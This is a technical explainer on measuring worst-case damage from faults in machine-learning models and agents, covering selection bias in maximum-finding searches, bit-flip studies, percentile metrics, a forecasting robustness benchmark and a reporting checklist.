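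Random variation causes a particular problem for a worst-case search. Suppose a tester runs each of 100 fault configurations ten times and reports the highest failure rate, and that all 100 have the same true failure rate of 20 percent.

A single configuration fails at least five times out of ten with probability 3.3 percent. With 100 configurations, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.033)^100 = 96 percent.

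The highest observed rate would average about 55 percent, and nearly half the time it would be 60 percent or more. The tester would report a dangerous fault even though no configuration is worse than any other. More runs reduce the error slowly. The highest rate would average about 30 percent with 100 runs per configuration and 23 percent with 1,000. With only two runs each, at least one configuration would almost certainly fail both times and appear to fail every time.

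When an agent's behaviour varies, the highest observed result tends to overstate the worst case. Let c* be the configuration that is truly the worst. The highest observed result is at least as high as the result for c*, which is correct on average. So the highest result averages at least the true worst case, and more whenever luck can put another configuration above c*. The rule that a found maximum can't exceed the worst-case damage therefore holds only if each measurement is exact.

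*ReliabilityBench* reports a separate experiment with 80 episodes per condition, in which agents failed once with time-outs, twice with partial replies, five times with rate limits and three times with a mixture of faults. It concludes that rate limits do the most harm. But if all four conditions were equally harmful, chance alone would put five or more of the 11 failures in at least one condition about 45 percent of the time. Rate limits may well be the most harmful, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

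The remedy is to leave the search data out of the final estimate, as with a search on a small sample of test examples. In the example above, the tester would run the configuration with the highest rate another 100 times. The failure rate in these fresh runs would be about 20 percent, give or take 8 points. Rubey and colleagues did something close to this in their replay, where they measured a fault on the whole benchmark after noticing it in one run.

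Fresh runs correct the estimate, but they can't rescue a search that picked the wrong configuration. Suppose one of the 100 configurations fails 60 percent of the time and the other 99 fail 20 percent of the time. After ten runs each, the bad one has the highest rate outright only about half the time. A tester can do better in stages:

1. Run all 100 configurations ten times and keep those that fail at least four times. The bad one survives with probability 95 percent, along with about 12 of the others.
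2. Run the survivors another 50 times each. The bad one now fails about 30 times and the others about 10, so it stands out clearly.
3. Run the winner 100 more times, and use only these runs for the final estimate.

This takes about 1,750 runs. The third stage is needed because the second also involves picking a maximum, although the resulting error is much smaller.

To compare several recovery methods fairly, Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, gave each the same 100 tasks and the same schedule of faults. Their own method, which chooses a repair to suit the type of failure, completed 98.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 94.5 percent for simply retrying. When each method had only one recovery attempt, the figures fell to 94.0 and 85.3 percent, so the damage from a fault also depends on how many attempts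 the system allows.

Matched schedules work well for comparing average damage, but they can bias comparisons of worst-case damage. If a tester searches for the fault that hurts agent A most and then tries it on agent B, B will usually look more robust, because nobody has searched for B's worst fault. Each agent needs a separate search with the same number of trials, followed by fresh runs.

### What "worst case" means for an agent

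For a system that always behaves the same way, D(c) is a single number. For an agent, it varies from run to run. Let D(c, r) be the damage in a run with fault configuration c and random choices r, measured against the agent's average score without faults. The worst-case damage for a budget of k faults is then

W(k) = max over c in C(k) of [average of D(c, r) over r].

The tester looks for the worst fault but judges each fault by the agent's average result over repeated runs, since the agent's behaviour varies. The worst single run would be a poor measure of a fault's effect, because some of the agents that Iannillo and colleagues tested failed to finish a few tasks even without faults. Their worst run would be a complete failure with or without a fault.

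Averaging over runs can still hide a rare but serious failure, such as a payment to the wrong account in one run out of 50. If that is the main concern, the tester can define damage as the increase in the probability of a wrong payment and search for the fault that causes the largest increase.

The definition also assumes that the fault configuration is fixed before the run starts. Suppose an agent needs an exchange rate, picks one of two tools at random and gives up if that tool is out of service. With a budget of one broken tool, breaking either one raises the failure rate by 50 percentage points, which is the worst-case damage. An adversary who sees which tool the agent picks and then disables it makes every run fail. The Switcher in MARTA has this advantage because it sees the state of the game before it acts. An adversary who watches the run can therefore do more damage than the worst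 case over fixed configurations.

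## What does a worst-case number certify, and what should be reported with it?

An exact worst-case result certifies that no configuration in the chosen fault space does more damage to the model, on the inputs and metric used. A proved bound also certifies a limit on the damage, but that limit may be higher than the true worst case. The exhaustive test of the malware-detecting decision tree showed that none of the 3,910 single faults on the list lowers recall by more than 60.1 points on the test programs. Changing the list, the tree, the programs or the metric could change the result.

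### What the number leaves out

The worst-case number doesn't depend on how likely the faults are. In the six-sensor system, W(2) is 60 points whether A and B fail together every week or once in a million years.

A worst-case number, even a proven one, also puts no limit on the error rate at larger fault budgets. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with random bit flips in its weights, then searched for the most harmful flips. The highest error rate they found was 10.1 percent with up to 80 flips and 69.9 percent with up to 160.

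Other kinds of fault need their own tests. Stutz and colleagues found that training image classifiers with random flips in the stored weights also reduced the damage from flips in intermediate results, but not from flips in the input images. A classifier trained this way had an error rate of 4.62 percent without faults. Flipping 0.1 percent of the input bits raised the average error of every classifier they tried to at least 7.7 percent.

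The worst case can also change with the inputs. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) ran a pretrained forecasting model, Chronos-2, on four sets of sensor data without retraining it, and applied the same eight kinds of sensor fault to each set. The worst kind multiplied the model's mean squared error by 1.16 on wind-turbine data and by 1.91 on road-traffic data. The traffic task also required longer forecasts of many more quantities, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

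A later version of a model may have a very different worst case even if its ordinary score hasn't changed. Windmann and colleagues trained another forecasting model, PatchTST, three times on air-quality data with different random seeds. Its error without faults was 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330. The worst kind of fault multiplied that error by 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. Someone who tested only the first version with faults and then retrained the model could not have detected the second version's weakness from its ordinary test results.

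A test can count damage that error detection and repair would prevent. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, studied single bit flips on a graphics card with error correction switched off. The most damaging flip lowered the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71.3 to 0.1 percent. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips, so the same fault would do no damage with error correction switched on. A test that changes the weights directly would give the same figure whether error correction was on or off.

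### What does a found maximum certify?

The largest damage found in a search certifies that at least that much damage is possible, provided that the tester measured it exactly or confirmed it with fresh runs. A low maximum may mean that the model is sturdy or that the search was weak.

Stutz and colleagues show how misleading a weak search can be. They compared two image classifiers, one of which they had trained with every weight clipped to between −0.05 and 0.05. Without faults, their error rates were 4.89 and 5.34 percent. The table gives the highest error rate that each search found with up to 320 bit flips:

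| Search | Unclipped model (%) | Clipped model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | 89.01 | 24.96 |
| New search, all layers, towards any wrong label | 8.54 | 24.04 |
| New search, all layers, towards one chosen label | 91.18 | 35.20 |
| New search, last layer only | 91.18 | 35.86 |
| New search, first convolutional layer only | 89.06 | 60.76 |

The clipped model is sturdier when judged by the highest values in each column, but a tester who ran only the second search would conclude that the unclipped model was much sturdier. For the clipped model, progressive bit search found 19.6 points of damage, while the best search found 55.4 with the same budget.

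The search confined to the first layer did better than those that could change any layer. As with the restricted search by Hector and colleagues, this proves that the wider searches missed the worst case. The true worst case for the clipped model may be higher still. The comparison doesn't show which method is more efficient, because Stutz and colleagues gave progressive bit search 5 restarts and their own method 80, across different settings.

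### From worst-case damage to expected damage

An operator whose system is exposed to accidental faults usually wants to know the expected damage. A worst-case result can give an upper limit on that damage if the operator also knows how often faults occur.

The limit given earlier for accidental faults becomes slightly tighter if W(k) counts only for runs within the budget. If N is the number of faults in a run, k the budget and M the greatest damage the metric allows, then

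average damage ≤ P(N ≤ k) × W(k) + P(N > k) × M.

Consider a larger version of the sensor example with 200 sensors. Losing A and B together still does 60 points of damage, and losing either alone does none. Each of the other 198 does 2 points, and the test has 100 points to lose. If each sensor fails independently in one run out of 2,000, the number of failures is very close to a Poisson distribution with mean 0.1:

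P(N = j) = e^−0.1 × 0.1^j / j!

With a budget of two faults, the probability of staying within it is 0.99985. The limit on average damage is

0.99985 × 60 + 0.00015 × 100 = 60.0 points.

This is correct but almost useless, because it treats every run within the budget as if A and B had failed. About 90 percent of runs have no fault at all. Using the worst case for each number of faults gives a much better limit:

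| Faults in a run | Probability | Greatest damage | Contribution to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90484 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09048 | 2 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 0.00452 | 60 | 0.271 |
| 3 or more | 0.00015 | 100 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.47 |

The average damage is therefore at most 0.47 points. The true average is about 0.2, because almost no double failures involve both A and B. An operator can calculate the tighter limit only if the tester reports both W(1) and W(2).

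Both limits hold only if the fault model includes every fault that occurs, the test inputs represent those in use, and the probabilities are right. The Poisson calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If a shared fault disabled five sensors in 1 percent of runs, the last row alone would contribute more than one point.

The values of W must be exact or proved. Suppose A and B also share a power supply that fails in one run out of 200, so the true average damage is about 0.5 points. A greedy search would report 4 points for two faults instead of 60. Using 4 in the calculation gives a supposed limit of about 0.28 points, which is below the true average, even if the probabilities for the number of faults are correct.

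For accuracy, M should be the full fault-free score, not just the drop from that score to random guessing, because some faults make a classifier do worse than guessing. Yan and colleagues describe an earlier search on analog chips that stopped at about the accuracy of guessing, whereas their 2022 search found errors that brought accuracy close to zero. Perplexity has no maximum, so this method can't put an upper limit on its average.

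### Choosing the budget

For accidental faults, the fault budget can be based on how likely faults are. In the 200-sensor system, runs with more than two faults add at most 0.015 points to the average, but runs with more than one could add almost half a point. A budget of two is therefore sensible for that system, unless failures share a cause or a single very bad run would be unacceptable.

For chosen faults, the budget depends on what the hardware allows. Lin and colleagues searched four memory banks on each of three graphics cards for bits that could flip. They found eight on one card, with at least one in each bank, and none on the other two.

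They tested four of the eight flips on image classifiers with float16 weights, trying each flip on up to 50 weights and reporting the greatest damage. Two of the flips fell on the top exponent bit of a weight, and each brought all five classifiers below 0.2 percent accuracy. The other two fell on mantissa bits and lowered average accuracy by 0.02 points. None of the flips fell on the top exponent bit of a float32 weight.

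A fault model that allows any bit of any weight to flip thus includes a huge number of flips that nobody has produced on this card. The worst-case damage under that model is still an upper bound on the damage achievable on the card. For the float16 classifiers, the bound is close to the achievable damage, because flipping two reachable bits was enough to cause nearly total failure. For float32 weights, the bound may be much too high.

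A tester could get a tighter result by including only the reachable bits, but finding them all is difficult. Lin and colleagues tested four of the card's memory banks, out of at least 192, so they covered at most about 2 percent of its memory. They expect that more testing would find harmful flips for float32 as well. The two cards that showed no flips aren't proved safe either, and built-in error correction may have hidden single flips on one of them.

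The reachable bits also differ from chip to chip. Stutz and colleagues measured different patterns of faulty bits on different memory chips, and they treat the pattern on a new chip as random. An engineer who plans to run a model on thousands of cards should therefore allow for flips in any bit, even if each card has only a few weak bits.

Error-correcting memory changes which combinations of flips matter. Since it usually detects up to two flips in a 64-bit word, undetected damage takes at least three in the same word. The image classifier DenseNet121, with its 58 million stored bits, has about 38 billion sets of three bits that share a word, compared with 3.3 × 10^22 sets of three overall. At a thousandth of a second per test, checking the first group would take about 14 months instead of a trillion years. (This ignores the memory's extra check bits and the possibility that it makes a wrong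 repair.)

How often several flips land in one word depends on the fault rate. If 1 percent of bits flip independently, Stutz and colleagues calculate that 13.5 percent of 64-bit words contain two or more flips. If one bit in a billion flips, about two words in 10^15 do. Error correction makes a budget of one flip largely irrelevant at the lower rate but offers little protection at the higher one. Lin and colleagues report that it also takes up 6.5 percent of the card's memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. Operators may leave it off, so testers need to state whether they assumed it was on.

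When no single budget is clearly right, testers can report damage for several. Stutz and colleagues did this for image classifiers trained in three ways. All three used weight clipping, and two also included bit flips during training, either random or chosen by a search. The table gives the highest error rate found with each budget:

| Training | Up to 160 flips (%) | Up to 320 (%) | Up to 480 (%) | Up to 640 (%) |
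|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 20.48 | 60.76 | 79.12 | 83.93 |
| Clipping and random flips | 14.66 | 33.86 | 54.24 | 80.36 |
| Clipping and searched flips | 15.20 | 26.22 | 55.06 | 77.43 |

The best training method changes at every step in the flip budget. Searched flips have a clear advantage over random flips at a budget of 320, but there is almost no difference at 160 or 480, so a paper that reported only one budget would reach a conclusion that depended on which one it chose.

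A curve of this kind can also reveal a failed search, because the true worst case never falls as the flip budget grows. For one model on a different image set, the highest error found fell from 99.94 percent with 240 flips to 99.51 percent with 320. Even this small drop shows that the second search missed a worse configuration. The tester can correct the figure without further testing by reporting the 240-flip maximum for 320 flips as well.

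### Is the worst case too rare to guide design?

Yan and colleagues argued in 2022 that designers of safety-critical systems, such as medical devices and aircraft flight controls, must consider the worst case "regardless of its likelihood". But in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023) put the probability of the worst case on an analog chip at less than 10^−100 and concluded that designers can safely ignore it in ordinary conditions.

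That conclusion depends on the combined probability of all the configurations that do severe damage, so a tiny probability for one of them isn't enough to support it. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a probability of about 10^−68, yet every shuffle produces one of these orders. For independent errors on analog chips, LeNet's 100,000 random runs without a collapse are better evidence that the combined probability is small. The argument doesn't apply when someone chooses the faults, and it is weaker when the errors share a cause.

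Yan and colleagues propose a more realistic target, k-th percentile performance, which is the score that a system falls below in only k percent of random cases. In one of their examples, 5 percent of chips would have an accuracy below 46.23 percent. To estimate the 1st percentile, they simulate 10,000 chips with random errors, sort the accuracies and take the 100th lowest. They give a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.9 percentage points.

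The percentile also works when the size of an error has no limit. The 2023 study models errors with a normal distribution, so very large errors are possible but rare. A worst case over every possible error is then meaningless unless the tester sets a cut-off, but the 1st percentile is still well defined.

Chip designers can improve this measure. They often train networks with normally distributed noise in the weights so that the networks tolerate errors. Yan and colleagues capped this noise at a threshold, which improved 1st percentile accuracy by up to 26 percent compared with uncapped noise.

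However, the percentile doesn't limit how bad the cases below it can be. If a company makes a million chips, about 10,000 will fall below the 1st percentile. Two designs could both have a 1st percentile accuracy of 90 percent, with the worst chips scoring 89 percent in one and 10 percent in the other.

The choice of k also determines which rare failures the score reflects. In the random bit-flip trials by Liu and Chen, OPT-125M collapsed in 5.2 percent of runs and Llama-2-7B in 0.1 percent. With k at 1 percent, the score that separates the worst 1 percent of runs from the rest would reveal OPT-125M's collapses but not Llama-2-7B's. A smaller k would include rarer failures but require more runs. With k at one in a million, a tester would need 100 million runs to get 100 results below the threshold.

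For mass-produced devices with independent errors, a tail percentile is a better design target than the worst case because it reflects what buyers will experience. But it is a poor substitute for a worst-case result when an adversary can choose the faults or when even one failure in a million is unacceptable.

### Do worst-case and average scores rank models differently?

Windmann and colleagues' benchmark makes it possible to check, because it reports both scores for the same models and faults. Each forecasting model receives 96 hours of sensor readings. The benchmark corrupts these readings in one of eight ways:

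- drift
- weakened signal
- noise
- a spike
- stretched timing
- compressed timing
- a stuck sensor
- missing data

Each test uses a random fault severity between none and the strongest setting. The score is the average error with faults divided by the error without them, so a score of 1 means no damage.

The worst-scenario score is the highest of these eight ratios. Each ratio averages over severity, timing and the choice of affected sensors, so the score identifies the worst kind of fault but not the worst combination of these, which could do much more damage.

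The table gives the results for the road-traffic data. SeasonalNaive, a simple baseline, repeats the values from 24 hours earlier.

| Model | Error without faults | Worst-scenario ratio | Mean ratio | Error in the worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.684 | 1.177 | 1.081 | 0.806 |
| SeasonalNaive | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.087 | 1.537 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 1.265 | 1.111 | 0.728 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 1.284 | 1.071 | 0.932 |
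| TSMixer | 0.631 | 1.290 | 1.113 | 0.814 |
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 1.676 | 1.296 | 0.759 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.293 | 1.150 |

On one of the four datasets, GRU has the lowest mean ratio but the fourth-lowest worst-scenario ratio, so the choice of measure changes which model looks most robust. On each of the other three, the same model ranks first on both measures. Two of those datasets rank all seven models in the same order on both measures. On the third, the main difference is that PatchTST ranks fourth by worst-scenario ratio and sixth by mean ratio.

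This agreement is partly due to the small number of scenarios. If no scenario reduces the error, the average increase over eight scenarios is at least one eighth of the largest increase. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that averages are safe to use in fault spaces with millions of configurations.

A model's error without faults is a worse guide to its robustness than its mean ratio. On the traffic data, PatchTST has the lowest error when the sensors work but the second-highest worst-scenario ratio. ModernTCN has a lower error than PatchTST when each is tested on its own worst scenario.

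The ratio can also mislead when used alone. SeasonalNaive has the second-lowest worst-scenario ratio in the table, but its forecasts are so poor even without faults that it has the highest error of the seven models under faults. Someone choosing a model also needs the absolute error.

Windmann and colleagues state that their benchmark's scores can't certify safety. The benchmark tests only one kind of fault at a time and doesn't estimate how often each kind occurs in real systems. They recommend using it to screen models before testing them on faults recorded from the system where the models will run.

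### When is a random-fault estimate the right measure?

Some systems contain so many faults that a worst-case search is of little use. For example, chip designers can save energy by lowering a memory's voltage below the level at which it works perfectly and accepting some wrong bits. According to Stutz and colleagues, tolerating errors in 1 percent of bits lets designers cut the memory's energy use by about 30 percent.

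One of their image classifiers has about 5.5 million weights of 8 bits each, so a bit error rate of 1 percent means roughly 440,000 wrong bits. In the tests above, 640 chosen flips raised the model's error rate to at least 77 percent under every training method, so 440,000 chosen flips would probably ruin every design.

The average over random faults is much more informative here. Stutz and colleagues estimated it from 50 random patterns of bit errors. They found that classifiers with 8-bit weights could save about 20 percent of the energy with less than 0.8 percentage points of extra error. With 4-bit weights, the saving was about 30 percent, with less than 2 points of extra error.

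A random-fault estimate is the right measure when nobody chooses the faults, their probabilities are known, and the losses add up over many runs or devices. For example, a company budgeting for repairs needs the expected number of failures. The random tests must also reproduce how faults occur together. On one of the memory chips Stutz and colleagues examined, errors clustered along columns, so flipping bits independently would have misrepresented that chip.

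### What to report

A worst-case figure should come with:

1. The fault model, including what each fault does, how long it lasts and which components the test left out.
2. The budget, its unit and the reason for choosing it, with results for smaller budgets.
3. The exact model version, number format, test inputs and metric, with the score without faults and, where relevant, the score expected from guessing.
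4. Whether the figure is exact, a proved bound or a found maximum. If the exact value is unknown, giving both a bound and a found maximum shows how large the uncertainty is.
5. For a found maximum, the search methods, the number of evaluations and restarts, and the results of any checks on the search.
6. The worst configuration itself, with its damage measured on inputs or runs that the search didn't use.
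7. The average and a tail percentile for random faults, with the probabilities assumed.
8. Any error correction, alarms or retries that were active during the test.
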